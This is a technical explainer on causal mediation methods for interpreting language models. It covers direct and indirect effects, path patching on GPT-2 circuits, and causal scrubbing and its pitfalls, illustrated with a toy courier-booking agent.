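Pearl compares the controlled direct effect with the natural direct effect using the example of a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it holds aspirin at the patient's untreated level, which is none. The controlled direct effect is also zero if aspirin is fixed at none, but it is positive if aspirin is fixed at one tablet.

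The controlled and natural effects suit different decisions. Someone deciding whether to prescribe a set dose of aspirin with the drug needs the controlled effect at that dose. A manufacturer who wants to remove the headaches needs the natural effect, because patients would then return to their usual aspirin use, and some take it for other reasons.

In the booking agent, fixing the heads at M(0) makes the controlled direct effect equal to the pure direct effect, 0.5. Fixing them at M(1) makes it equal to the total direct effect, 3. Replacing the heads' outputs with an average over many lists gives a third number, and the average would no longer encode the prices on the agent's current list. Natural effects preserve that information because they use the values recorded for each list.

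*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* presents VanderWeele's four-part split, which connects the controlled effect with the others. It divides the pure direct effect into the controlled direct effect at a reference value and the remainder, called the "reference interaction". If the goal switch had an effect of 1.2 with the heads held at their average, the reference interaction would be 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, and the four parts would still sum to the total effect, 1.2 − 0.7 + 2.5 + 1 = 4. The reference interaction is zero when the reference value is M(0).

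The controlled direct effect is computed by fixing the mediator, which blocks the path through it. There is no corresponding controlled indirect effect because the direct path has no intermediate variable to fix. Pearl instead left the treatment at baseline and set the mediator to the value it would take under treatment, which is the third run. The same paper generalizes this idea to effects along any chosen set of arrows, which is the basis of path patching.

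### The cross-world assumption

In studies of people, researchers cannot observe Y(1, M(0)), so they must infer it from other data. A small invented trial based on Pearl's drug example shows how wrong that inference can be. Everyone on the drug takes aspirin, as do half of those off it. Patients recover only if they take both the drug and aspirin, and half of those who take both recover. The total effect of the drug is therefore to raise the recovery rate by 50 percentage points, from 0% to 50%.

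How much of this effect is direct depends on what would happen if patients took the drug but kept the aspirin habits they have without it. If the half who take aspirin anyway are the same people who can recover, all of them would still recover, and the whole effect would be direct. If the people who can recover are the other half, nobody would recover, and the whole effect would run through aspirin. A trial that puts each patient in one group produces the same recovery rates in both cases, even if it assigns both the drug and the aspirin at random, because it can't show whether the patients who would take aspirin without the drug are the same ones who can recover.

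Researchers usually fill this gap with an assumption called cross-world independence:

Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′), given X

where a and a′ are different treatments and X stands for the characteristics measured beforehand. In the invented trial, this means that among otherwise similar patients, those who take aspirin without the drug are no more and no less likely to respond to the drug with aspirin. The average outcome then follows from ordinary trial data:

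average of Y(1, M(0)) = Σₓ Σₘ (average outcome with treatment, mediator m and characteristics x) × (share with mediator m among untreated people with characteristics x) × (share of people with characteristics x)

With no characteristics to adjust for, half of the patients take aspirin when untreated and half of those would recover, so the pure direct effect is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Half of the total effect now counts as direct. This figure depends as much on the assumption as on the data. It would be wrong if, for instance, the patients who take aspirin unprompted were in more pain and therefore responded differently.

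The cross-world assumption is named for the two hypothetical worlds it connects, one with treatment and one without. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), no physical experiment can ensure that it holds. Robins and Greenland had already shown that even a randomized crossover trial, which gives each patient both treatments in turn, cannot in general separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. In such a trial, no patient takes the drug while their aspirin intake is held at the level it would have without the drug. Researchers most often look for violations in which the treatment affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, but *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives a practical example in which the assumption fails even though the treatment affects no such cause.

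Part of the dispute is over which assumptions a causal graph implies. Nabi and Benkeser explain that Pearl's standard model gives each variable its own independent source of random variation, which implies cross-world independence. Robins's model restricts only what happens within a single hypothetical world, so the same graph does not settle whether cross-world independence holds. Someone who prefers Robins's model can therefore accept every arrow in the graph and still reject the estimate of the direct effect.

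Researchers who reject the assumption have several alternatives, which Nabi and Benkeser also review:

- *Interventional effects* replace each person's own M(a′) with a random draw from the values that people have under a′. They need no cross-world assumption, but they describe a policy of reassigning the mediator, which may not match how the treatment works.
- *Separable effects* imagine a treatment with two components, one acting only through the mediator and one only around it. For a vaccine with some ingredients that produce immunity and others that cause side effects this can be realistic. For many treatments it is hard to say what the components would be.
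- *Bounds* give the range of effects that fits the data without the assumption. In the invented trial, the pure direct effect could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5, a range that runs from an entirely indirect effect to an entirely direct one.

### Why a network avoids the problem

In a network, the fourth run computes Y(1, M(0)) directly for each courier list.

The experimenter doesn't need an independence assumption, because nothing has to be matched across cases. The goal state may have a large direct effect on the same lists where the heads carry a strong price signal. In a human trial, such a link would bias the estimate. Here each list has its own four runs, so the effects computed for each list already reflect the link before the experimenter averages them.

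The logits for a courier's name are deterministic, but the finished booking command can vary between runs if the agent samples its tokens. The experimenter can make the agent always choose the highest-scoring token, or repeat each run many times and compare booking rates. If the agent writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning may differ in length between runs, and then there is no obvious position at which to insert a recorded head output.

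### Gender bias in GPT-2

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, by Vig and colleagues, was the first major application of these definitions to language models. It examined gender bias, mainly in versions of OpenAI's GPT-2. A typical prompt was "The nurse said that", and the outcome was the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". One model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. The treatment, replacing "nurse" with "man", raised the ratio to about 13.1.

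Vig and colleagues measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect for this prompt was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The logit difference changed by about 4.5. They used the original prompt as the baseline for both the direct and the indirect effect, so in the terms used here they measured the pure direct and pure indirect effects.

The first experiment combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. The mediators were neurons at the position of the profession word, alone or in groups. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in the largest version. It was 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, so the bias came from training. Switching about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of switching all of them.

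In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate indirect effects added up to only 4.0, while switching the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. The paper interprets this gap as synergy between neurons, but some of it may come from measuring effects with a ratio. Suppose ten neurons each double the ratio of "he" to "she". Each has an effect of 1 by itself, for a sum of 10, but together they multiply the ratio by 1,024, an effect of 1,023. Their contributions to the logit difference would add. Whether neurons appear to interact can thus depend on the outcome measure, which is another reason to prefer the logit difference.

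The second experiment used harder sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and treated attention heads as the mediators. The model scored two continuations: "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The treatment changed "she" to "he". The experimenters then switched only the attention weights, which determine how much the pronoun's position reads from each earlier word.

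Here the total effects were much smaller, averaging 0.25 in GPT-2 small and 1.05 in the largest version on one set of sentences. In every version except the smallest, the indirect effect through all heads together was larger than the direct effect. Vig and colleagues suggest that the direct effect may come partly from the pronoun's own representation, since "he" might make "was caring" less likely no matter whom it refers to. That effect would bypass the step of working out whom the pronoun refers to, as when the courier network answers "Alder" without comparing prices.

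The direct and indirect effects in this second experiment nearly added up to the total effect, which surprised the researchers because the model is far from linear. By the formulas above, the interaction was therefore close to zero. They checked this by measuring each head's indirect effect both with the rest of the model at baseline and with the rest switched. A line fitted to these pairs of measurements across all heads and examples had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, so the pure and total indirect effects were almost equal on average. The line explained 78% of the variation, so individual cases could still have sizable interactions.

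Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain the near-additivity by the smallness of the change from "she" to "he". They prove that the interaction can be no larger than a product of three numbers:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the mediator) × (change in what bypasses it) × (maximum curvature of the later computation)

Curvature measures how far the later layers' response is from linear. If the first two changes are both halved, the limit on the interaction falls to a quarter, while the direct and indirect effects fall only by about half. The interaction is therefore negligible compared with the effects when the changes are small enough. It is zero even for large changes if the later layers respond linearly over the relevant range.

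A small change in wording can cause a large change inside the network. Replacing "nurse" with "man" multiplied the ratio of "he" to "she" by more than 90. The first experiment cannot show whether interactions were large in that case, because the neurons at the profession word together carry the entire effect, which leaves a direct effect of zero and nothing for them to interact with. Switching an agent from "cheapest" to "fastest" is meant to change which facts it uses and which courier it books, so there is little reason to expect the effects to add up as they did for the pronouns. Later measurements on other tasks found large interactions. Once the experimenter has the two unpatched outcomes and one mixed run, checking for an interaction takes one more run per list.

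## Isolating one route with path patching

Patching a goal state changes the input of every later part that reads the residual stream, so the change in the answer combines the effects of every route from the goal state to the answer. Holding a mediator at its baseline value separates the routes that pass through it from those that avoid it, but each group may still contain many routes. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe the same problem for a single attention head. After patching the head's output, a researcher can't tell whether it influenced the logits directly or through a later part. Path patching lets the changed activation reach only the later parts that the researcher chooses.

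### A network with three parts

Suppose a simplified booking agent has three parts, A, B and C, and each outputs one number. A holds the goal state, 1 for "cheapest" and 3 for "fastest". B doubles A's output. C adds A and B, subtracts 4, and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. The logit for "Birch" minus the logit for "Alder" is A + B + C − 5.

| Prompt | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
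| cheapest | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| fastest | 3 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

Patching A = 3 into the "cheapest" run changes B and C as well, so the outcome rises by 11, from −2 to 9. A can affect the outcome directly, through B, through C, or through B and then C, and the total of 11 doesn't show how much each route contributes.

### Sending a change along one route

Path patching needs a *sender*, whose activation the experimenter changes, and a *receiver*, the later part that the change may reach. With A as the sender and C as the receiver, the procedure takes four runs:

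1. Run the network on the "cheapest" prompt and save every activation: A = 1, B = 2, C = 0.
2. Run it on the "fastest" prompt and save the sender's activation, A = 3.
3. Run the "cheapest" prompt with A set to 3 and B frozen at its saved value of 2. Let C recompute, which gives 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. Save this value and ignore the run's answer.
4. Run the "cheapest" prompt again with A and B untouched, and insert the saved 1 as the output of C. Let everything after C recompute, and read the outcome: 1 + 2 + 1 − 5 = −1.

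The outcome has risen from −2 to −1, so the effect through the direct route from A to C is 1. The fourth run is necessary because A still has its changed value in the third run and also adds to the outcome directly there.

If the receiver is B, the fourth run inserts B = 6 and lets C recompute, and the outcome rises by 7. This rise includes both B's direct effect on the outcome and its effect through C. To separate them, the experimenter repeats the procedure with B as the sender and C as the receiver.

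| Route | Change in the outcome |
|---|---|
| A → outcome | 2 |
| A → B → outcome | 4 |
| A → C → outcome | 1 |
| A → B → C → outcome | 3 |
| All four together | 11 |

The separate effects add up to only 10. On the "cheapest" prompt, A and B sum to 3, which is 1 below the threshold at which C starts to respond. When either route into C is patched alone, the first 1 of the increase only brings the sum up to the threshold. When both routes are patched together, that 1 is lost once instead of twice. Path patching therefore does not remove interactions, and the sum of single-route effects can miss part of the total effect.

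### Tracing a circuit backward in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to study how GPT-2 small identifies an indirect object, the person who receives something. In "After Anna and Tom went to the school, Tom gave a ring to", the next word should be "Anna". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56. For the second input, the researchers replaced the names with three unrelated ones, which kept the grammar but removed the clue that one name occurs twice.

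They worked backward from the answer. With the final residual stream as the receiver, three heads in layers 9 and 10 made the largest positive contributions. These heads attend to the name that should come next and copy it. (Other heads take over if these are disabled.)

The next step was to find out what makes the copying heads attend to the right name. A head compares a *query* vector from its own position with a *key* vector from each position it could read. This comparison determines where it attends, and the head then carries over *value* vectors from those positions. Any of the three can be the receiver. With the copying heads' queries as the receiver, four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out, and patching them made the copying heads attend more to the repeated name. Another round, with the values of those four heads as the receiver, led to heads that detect the repetition. The finished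 circuit had 26 heads.

Path patching found these routes but did not show what information they carry. To find out, Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the four middle heads from sentences that changed either the repeated name or its position. The results roughly followed

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 if that information is unchanged and −1 if it is reversed, and "name" is 0 if the name is unrelated. The four heads mostly pass on where the repeated name stands, and only to a lesser extent which name it is. They influence the answer by changing where later heads read.

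A goal representation could similarly steer the computation by changing which facts later heads retrieve. Merullo and colleagues studied GPT-2 Medium on a task closer to the courier example. The prompt lists three objects with their colors and asks for the color of one of them, so the question determines which color the model should retrieve, as the customer's request determines which courier to book. Using path patching to the queries of the copying heads, they identified three heads that bring in information from the question. When they stopped these heads from attending to the relevant words, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among the three colors would give. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads left accuracy at 49.9%. The question thus affects the answer by influencing which color the model copies, although even the intact model copied the wrong one about half the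 time.

### Any set of routes

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalized the method from one sender and one receiver to any set of routes from input to output. They write the network's computation out in full and give each occurrence of the input its own label. Their running example has the same connections as the three-part network above, for which the formula would be

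outcome = C(B(x₃) + x₂) + B(x₁) + x₀ − 5

Here B(x) = 2x and C(s) = max(s − 4, 0). The input x₀ goes directly to the outcome, x₁ goes through B, x₂ goes through C, and x₃ goes through B and then C. If all four are equal, the formula gives the ordinary output. Setting x₃ to 3 and leaving the others at 1 switches only the longest route and raises the outcome by 3, as in the table.

The number of routes grows exponentially with depth. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, and a signal can pass through or skip each one, giving more than 16 million routes even before counting separate heads and positions. Researchers therefore group routes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also use the same second input for every switched route so that the program can reuse intermediate results.

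They also test in the opposite direction from Wang and colleagues. They keep the routes they consider important on the original input, switch all the others, and expect the output to stay the same. The two directions can give different effect sizes for the same route, just as the pure and total indirect effects differ. In the three-part network, switching only x₃ from baseline adds 3, but switching only x₃ back after everything has been switched removes 4.

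Path patching can also measure how much a plausible explanation leaves out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard explanation of how a small two-layer model continues a phrase it has seen before, in which one head records at each token which token came before it, and a later head uses that record to find what followed last time. The routes in this explanation accounted for only 28.2% of what the later heads contribute to the model's predictions. Adding other routes, some of which the researchers found by examining where the explanation failed, raised this to 73.5%.

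### The recanting witness

Researchers defined effects along chosen routes long before anyone applied them to language models. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) asked when experiments can measure such an effect. In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. All of these except the headaches affect survival directly.

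Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. We then have to give pneumonia two values at once, using its value with AZT for the direct route to survival and its value without AZT for the route through antibiotics. Researchers call such a variable a recanting witness, because it is like a witness who changes their story. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) credits the idea to Avin and colleagues.

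The general condition is that a variable W is a recanting witness if

- the treatment affects W along a route that the researcher wants to include,
- W affects the outcome along another included route, and
- W also affects the outcome along an excluded route.

Avin and colleagues proved that if such a variable exists, even experiments on every variable in the graph cannot in general determine the effect. The corresponding question about painkillers does not have this problem, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

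The obstacle is again the cross-world problem. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that the calculation requires the joint distribution of the variable's values with and without treatment, meaning how often each pair of values occurs.

In the three-part network, B is a recanting witness for the route A → B → C → outcome, because it has to be 6 as an input to C and 2 where it adds to the outcome directly. The experimenter can compute B twice and use each value where it is needed. Using the labels x₃ and x₁ does this, and so does the four-run procedure, which uses B = 6 in the third run and B = 2 in the fourth.

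### What to freeze

The third run of path patching depends on which parts the experimenter freezes, and published studies differ on this.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, change a sender head and let the whole network recompute with nothing frozen. They then save the receiver head's new output and insert only that output into a clean run. In the three-part network, B would rise to 6 and C to 5, and inserting C = 5 would raise the outcome by 5 instead of 1. The result includes every route from A to C, so the researchers say that their "total-effect" scores do not establish direct communication between two heads. They also note that a score cannot exceed the receiver's own influence on the output, so the method is biased toward pairs with a strong receiver.

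Wang and colleagues freeze all other attention heads but recompute the MLP layers and normalization, which rescales each layer's input from the residual stream. The measured effect along the route from A to C is therefore 1 if B is a head, which stays frozen, and 5 if B is an MLP layer, which is recomputed. Under this rule, a "direct" effect passes through no other attention head but may pass through several MLP layers.

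This matters for goal representations because MLP layers can select the answer. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model favored endings above 32. Attention heads brought the starting year to the last position, and MLP layers there raised the scores of later years. If the experimenter froze only the other heads, the effect of a head carrying "32" would count as direct even though it passed through those MLP layers. In the booking agent, a goal state could likewise have a large "direct" effect because an MLP layer compares prices or turns "cheapest" into "Alder".

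Treating MLP layers as separate parts avoids this ambiguity. Hanna and colleagues could change what the layer 10 MLP sent to the logits without changing what it sent to layer 11. To test how layer 10 attention acted through the layer 10 MLP, they patched two routes together, one from that MLP directly to the logits and one that first passed through the layer 11 MLP.

Feature circuits use another rule. Their nodes are learned features instead of whole heads and layers. Researchers first train *transcoders*, which imitate MLP layers using many features, only a few of which are active on any one input. They then freeze two things at their values on the prompt under study: each head's attention pattern, which is how much it reads from each position, and the factor by which normalization rescales the residual stream. With these fixed, an active feature's effect on the input of a later feature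 is linear as long as it passes through no other feature. The weight of the edge between them is

edge weight = activation of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

The connection strength is how much one unit of the earlier feature adds to the later feature's input, including what passes through the residual stream and all the frozen heads between them. If A, B and C were features, the edges into C on the "fastest" prompt would have weights of 3 from A and 6 from B, which add up with the constant −4 to C's input of 5. No interaction appears, because the weights describe C's input before C applies its threshold. The weights are also specific to one prompt. On the "cheapest" prompt, the contributions of 1, 2 and −4 sum to −1, so C stays at 0.

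Freezing attention patterns removes every effect on where heads read, which is a serious drawback for studying goals. The four middle heads in the indirect-object circuit work mainly by changing the queries of the copying heads, so this route would be almost invisible. In the booking agent, a feature circuit could show price information flowing to the answer without showing that the goal "cheapest" made the heads read the prices. A side channel that raises the score of "Alder" directly would still appear, so a researcher who relied on the edges alone might find it but miss the goal's effect on where the heads read.

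| Frozen | Result for A and C | What a nonzero result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Outcome rises by 5 | A affects the outcome through C, by any route into C |
| All other heads | Outcome rises by 1 if B is a head, 5 if B is an MLP layer | A affects C without passing through another head |
| All other parts | Outcome rises by 1 | A affects C through the residual stream alone |
| Attention patterns and normalization | A adds 3 to C's input on the "fastest" prompt | A contributes to C's input on this prompt, given where the heads read |

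### Rhymes at the line break

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) combined probes, ordinary patching and a form of path patching to study how models write rhyming couplets. Ma and Rui gave 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and let them write the second. They tested whether a model prepares the rhyme at the line break, before it writes the second line, and whether it uses what it has prepared.

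In the largest model of each family, linear probes could predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. They did much better there than at the first word of the new line, even though that word is closer to the rhyme. The advantage grew with model size, rising in Gemma-3 from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. Ma and Rui point out that the line break might only be attending strongly to the rhyme word, with no later computation using the result.

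To test whether the model used the rhyme information, they patched in states from a run whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear", and counted how often the second line rhymed with the new word. They used five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break had the most effect at layer 33, where it redirected the rhyme in 63% of completions (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Patching the rhyme word itself worked well in early layers but became much less effective around layer 30, where patching the line break began to work.

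In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, while patching the rhyme word worked throughout. Replacing the line break's states at all layers at once redirected 1% of completions in Qwen and 2% in Llama, compared with 67% in Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui also added the average difference between two rhyme groups to the state. This method needed far more data but showed the same contrast between the three models. The probes had found the rhyme at the line break in all three, so decoding alone would have suggested a mechanism that Qwen and Llama do not use.

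Ma and Rui then looked for the heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Patching single heads had no measurable effect, so they ranked heads by how strongly each attended from the line break to the rhyme word and patched the top ones together. Patching the top three had almost no effect, but patching the top five redirected 46% of completions.

Copying the heads' outputs from the other run does not show that the change came from the rhyme word, so Ma and Rui also used path patching in two stages. In the first, they ran the original prompt with only the state at the rhyme word replaced and saved the outputs of the chosen heads at the line break. In the second, they inserted those outputs into a clean run. Patching the five heads this way redirected 57% of completions, about 90% of the 63% redirected by replacing the whole state. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect,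 and neither did patching MLP layers at the line break in a separate test.

The 57% figure is the highest result from tests with different numbers of heads. The rate was between 44% and 57% with five to nine heads, and 32% with fifteen. The confidence interval for the 90% share extends past 100% because there were only five pairs of prompts. Reading much into the difference between 46% and 57% would be risky.

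The procedure also does not show that the rhyme word directly affects each of the five heads, because the first stage does not appear to freeze any other parts of the model. Three of the heads are in layer 28 and two are in layer 30, so the later two could be responding partly to the output of the earlier three. As with the method of Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, the result supports the claim that the rhyme word acts through this group of heads, whether directly or through other parts of the model. Ma and Rui could isolate the direct routes by repeating the first stage with all other heads and MLP layers frozen.

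Both stages trace the rhyme only as far as the line break. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model uses this state in ordinary writing or whether it matters only when an experimenter inserts it. The rhyme word loses its influence at the same depth where the line break gains it, which is some evidence for ordinary use. But the state might shape the choice of words throughout the line so that they lead up to the rhyme, or it might only raise the scores of rhyming words once the line is about to end. Telling these apart would take another round of path patching, with the line break as the sender and the components that determine each later word as the receivers.

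## Testing a whole account of the routes with causal scrubbing

Path patching measures how much of an effect takes the routes a researcher has chosen. After enough rounds, the researcher may have an account of the whole computation, covering what each important part represents and which later parts use it. For the booking agent, the account might be that the goal state affects the booking only by determining which facts the heads bring to the answer position. Testing this account means checking that the goal state has no effect through any other route, and there are so many other routes that testing them one at a time would be impractical.

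Causal scrubbing tests all of an account's claims about the routes together. If the account is correct, a researcher should be able to replace many of the network's activations with activations from other prompts without worsening the model's performance. If performance drops, the account is wrong or incomplete. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced an algorithm that works out which replacements an account permits and makes as many of them as possible in a single run.

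### Two graphs and a mapping

A scrubbing hypothesis has three components:

- *The network's graph.* Its nodes are computations, such as the output of one head. The researcher may split or merge nodes, provided that the graph still gives the network's output on every input in the dataset.
- *A simpler graph of claimed variables.* Its nodes are things a person can understand, such as "the customer wants the cheapest delivery".
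- *A mapping.* It assigns each claimed variable its own node in the network's graph. Wherever the simpler graph has an arrow, the network's graph must have one too.

Nodes and arrows that the mapping leaves out count as irrelevant to the behavior. The mapping implies only that two prompts with the same value of a variable have interchangeable activations at the corresponding node. It doesn't specify which numbers stand for "cheapest".

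### The algorithm

The algorithm works backward from the output:

1. Draw a reference prompt at random. Its correct answer will be used to score the run.
2. Starting at the output node, list the nodes that feed directly into it.
3. For each of these that the account includes, draw a new prompt on which the claimed variable has the same value as on the reference prompt. Treat the new prompt as the reference for that node, and repeat steps 2 to 4 there.
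4. For the inputs that the account leaves out, draw one prompt with no restriction and copy their activations from it.
5. Where a branch reaches the network's input, use the prompt drawn for that branch. Then compute forward to the output.
6. Repeat for many reference prompts and average the loss, a number that is higher the worse the model's predictions are.

In step 4, all the left-out inputs to a node share one random prompt. Otherwise, the result would depend on whether the researcher drew a layer as one node or as many.

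The score compares three losses:

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the original model, and L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements. L_baseline is the loss under an account that explains nothing. Researchers often obtain it by shuffling the correct answers among the prompts. A score of 100% means the scrubbed model performs as well as the original on average. The score isn't a true proportion, because it can be negative or exceed 100%.

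### A goal with one claimed route

Suppose the booking agent's goal state affects the answer in two ways. A comparison part reads the goal state and the courier list, and adds 3 to the logit of the courier that serves the goal. The goal state also directly adds 2 to Alder's logit when the goal is "cheapest" and 2 to Birch's when it is "fastest". Customers ask for the cheapest and the fastest courier equally often. Alder is cheaper and slower than Birch on three lists out of four, and the reverse is true on the fourth.

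The outcome is the margin, the logit for the correct courier minus the logit for the other. When Alder is the cheaper courier, the two influences agree and the margin is 5. When Birch is cheaper, they conflict and the margin is 1. The average margin is 4.

A researcher claims that the goal affects the answer only through the comparison. The simpler graph therefore has arrows from the goal and the list to the comparison, and from the comparison to the answer, but no arrow directly from the goal to the answer. Suppose the reference prompt asks for the cheapest delivery, and the right answer is Alder.

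| Activation | What the new prompt must have in common | Possible draw |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the comparison part | The right courier (Alder) with the reference prompt | A "fastest" prompt on which Alder is faster |
| Goal state that the comparison part reads | The goal ("fastest") with the prompt just drawn | Any "fastest" prompt |
| List states that the comparison part reads | The cheaper courier (Birch) with the prompt drawn for the comparison part | Any list on which Birch is cheaper |
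| Goal state that acts directly on the logits | Nothing | Any prompt |

The goal state that the comparison part reads has to match the goal in the prompt drawn for that part, so that the goal and the list together still favor Alder. It doesn't have to match the goal in the reference prompt.

The comparison part therefore adds 3 to the right courier on every run. The direct influence now comes from a random request, so it favors the right courier half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The margin is then 5 or 1, and averages 3. Shuffling the right answers gives an average margin of 0. If the loss is the negative of the margin, the score is (0 + 3)/(0 + 4), or 75%. Without the direct route, the same account would have scored 100%.

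### Balanced brackets

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) describes the method's first two tests in detail. One used a three-layer transformer, with two heads per layer, that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and if, reading from right to left, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones.

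Their first account was that two heads deliver the result of the first check to the output and a third head delivers the result of the second. It recovered 88% of the loss. They had also noticed that the first two heads respond to whether the string begins with an opening bracket, and adding this to the account raised the score to 93%. They then made the account more specific by adding a claim about where the heads get their information.

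| Account | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads check the counts, and a third checks the order | 88% |
| The two heads also check the first bracket | 93% |
| As above, with claims about the inputs to the two counting heads | 88% |
| As in the 93% account, with claims about the input to the order-checking head at each position | 77% |
| The same, with a more accurate description of what that head receives | 84% |
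| Claims about the inputs to all three heads | 72% |

A more specific account permits more replacements, so its score usually falls unless the added claims are right. The test of the last account combined activations from up to 51 strings in one run.

The baseline makes these percentages look better. The untouched model had a loss of 0.0003, and shuffling the correct answers raised it to 4.30, because the model is confident and confident errors add a lot to the loss. Under the last account the loss was 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of about 0.57. The scrubbed model still classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

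One increase in the score was misleading. When Chan and colleagues split the input to the order-checking head into several terms and drew most of them from different strings, the score rose from 77% to 84%, although the account now permitted more replacements. The score rose because mixing the strings diluted a signal that the account had missed. Chan and colleagues do not consider the gain legitimate, because the finer account also permits drawing all the terms from the same string, which brings the score back to 77%.

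### Continuing a repeated phrase

The second test was on induction, the continuation of a repeated phrase. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later studied the same behavior with path patching. If a text has mentioned "Dursley" and later reaches "Durs", the model should predict "ley". In the standard explanation, a first-layer head records at each position which token came before it. An induction head in the second layer then finds the position where that recorded token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position.

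*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) examines a two-layer model without MLP layers, on text where induction is likely to help. The model's loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when the two induction heads received a different text. The researchers used 0.213 as the baseline, so their scores measure how much of this difference an account recovers.

They first tested each part of the standard explanation separately. The claim that the induction heads' values depend only on the token at each position recovered 90%. The claim that their keys depend only on the previous token, through the recording head, recovered 79%. The claim that their queries depend only on the current token recovered 51%. All three claims together recovered 35%.

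| Account | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Queries and keys may depend on the last three tokens | 76% |
| The recording head and three heads that attend to repeated tokens run without any replacements | 91% |
| Those three heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

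The researchers preferred the last account to the one that scored 91%. Running four heads without replacements preserves whatever they do, so it explains little about them. The last account includes a definite claim about three of these heads and scores only five percentage points lower.

The 35% here and the 88% for brackets are not on the same scale, because each score depends on its baseline. If the induction test had shuffled the next tokens, the baseline loss would have been far higher, and even the standard explanation would have scored close to 100%.

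A few months after the results came out, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, wrote of middling scores in the discussion of Redwood Research's post, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". A score of 50% could come from an account that is basically right but misses many small factors, or from one that is badly wrong. In a later review he still considered the score the most reasonable measure available, but said that the poor results had helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability. He suggested that others had rarely adopted the method because it is tedious to implement and makes explanations look bad. Someone replied that it had been used successfully on very small models, including one trained on modular arithmetic.

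### What a high score leaves open

A false account can score 100% if the replacements help on some prompts as much as they hurt on others. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) shows this with a program that adds up a list of numbers and then wrongly adds 2, so its error is always 2. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1. Under a false account, the program ignores this number, so causal scrubbing can replace it at random. Half of the replacements change nothing, a quarter bring the error to 0, and a quarter bring it to 4, so the average error is still 2.

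The same thing can happen in the booking agent. Suppose Alder is now cheaper on exactly half of the lists, which is otherwise good practice because it separates the goal from the answer. The original margin is 5 on half of the lists and 1 on the other half, and scrubbing the direct route leaves the average at 3. The one-route account therefore scores 100%, although the side channel is as strong as before. Averaging the two halves separately reveals the mistake, because the margin falls from 5 to 3 where Alder is cheaper and rises from 1 to 3 where Birch is.

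Another remedy is to use the worst replacement the account permits instead of averaging over random ones. In this example, always choosing the goal state that favors the wrong courier would reduce the average margin from 3 to 1. In the discussion under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, its authors agree that a worst-case test would catch their examples of cancellation, but they expect it to give less information about how wrong an account is.

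An account can also pass because it specifies very little. In the bracket test, if the account is only that the whole network represents whether a string is balanced, scrubbing swaps outputs only between strings with the same correct answer, so the average loss doesn't change. *Practical Pitfalls* describes a program that decides whether x is greater than y by checking whether 1/x is less than 1/y. An account with a single node for "x is greater than y" scores perfectly but leaves out the reciprocals. More detailed accounts are easier to refute. For a program that added four digits in a fixed order, scrubbing produced higher losses for accounts that got more of the order wrong.

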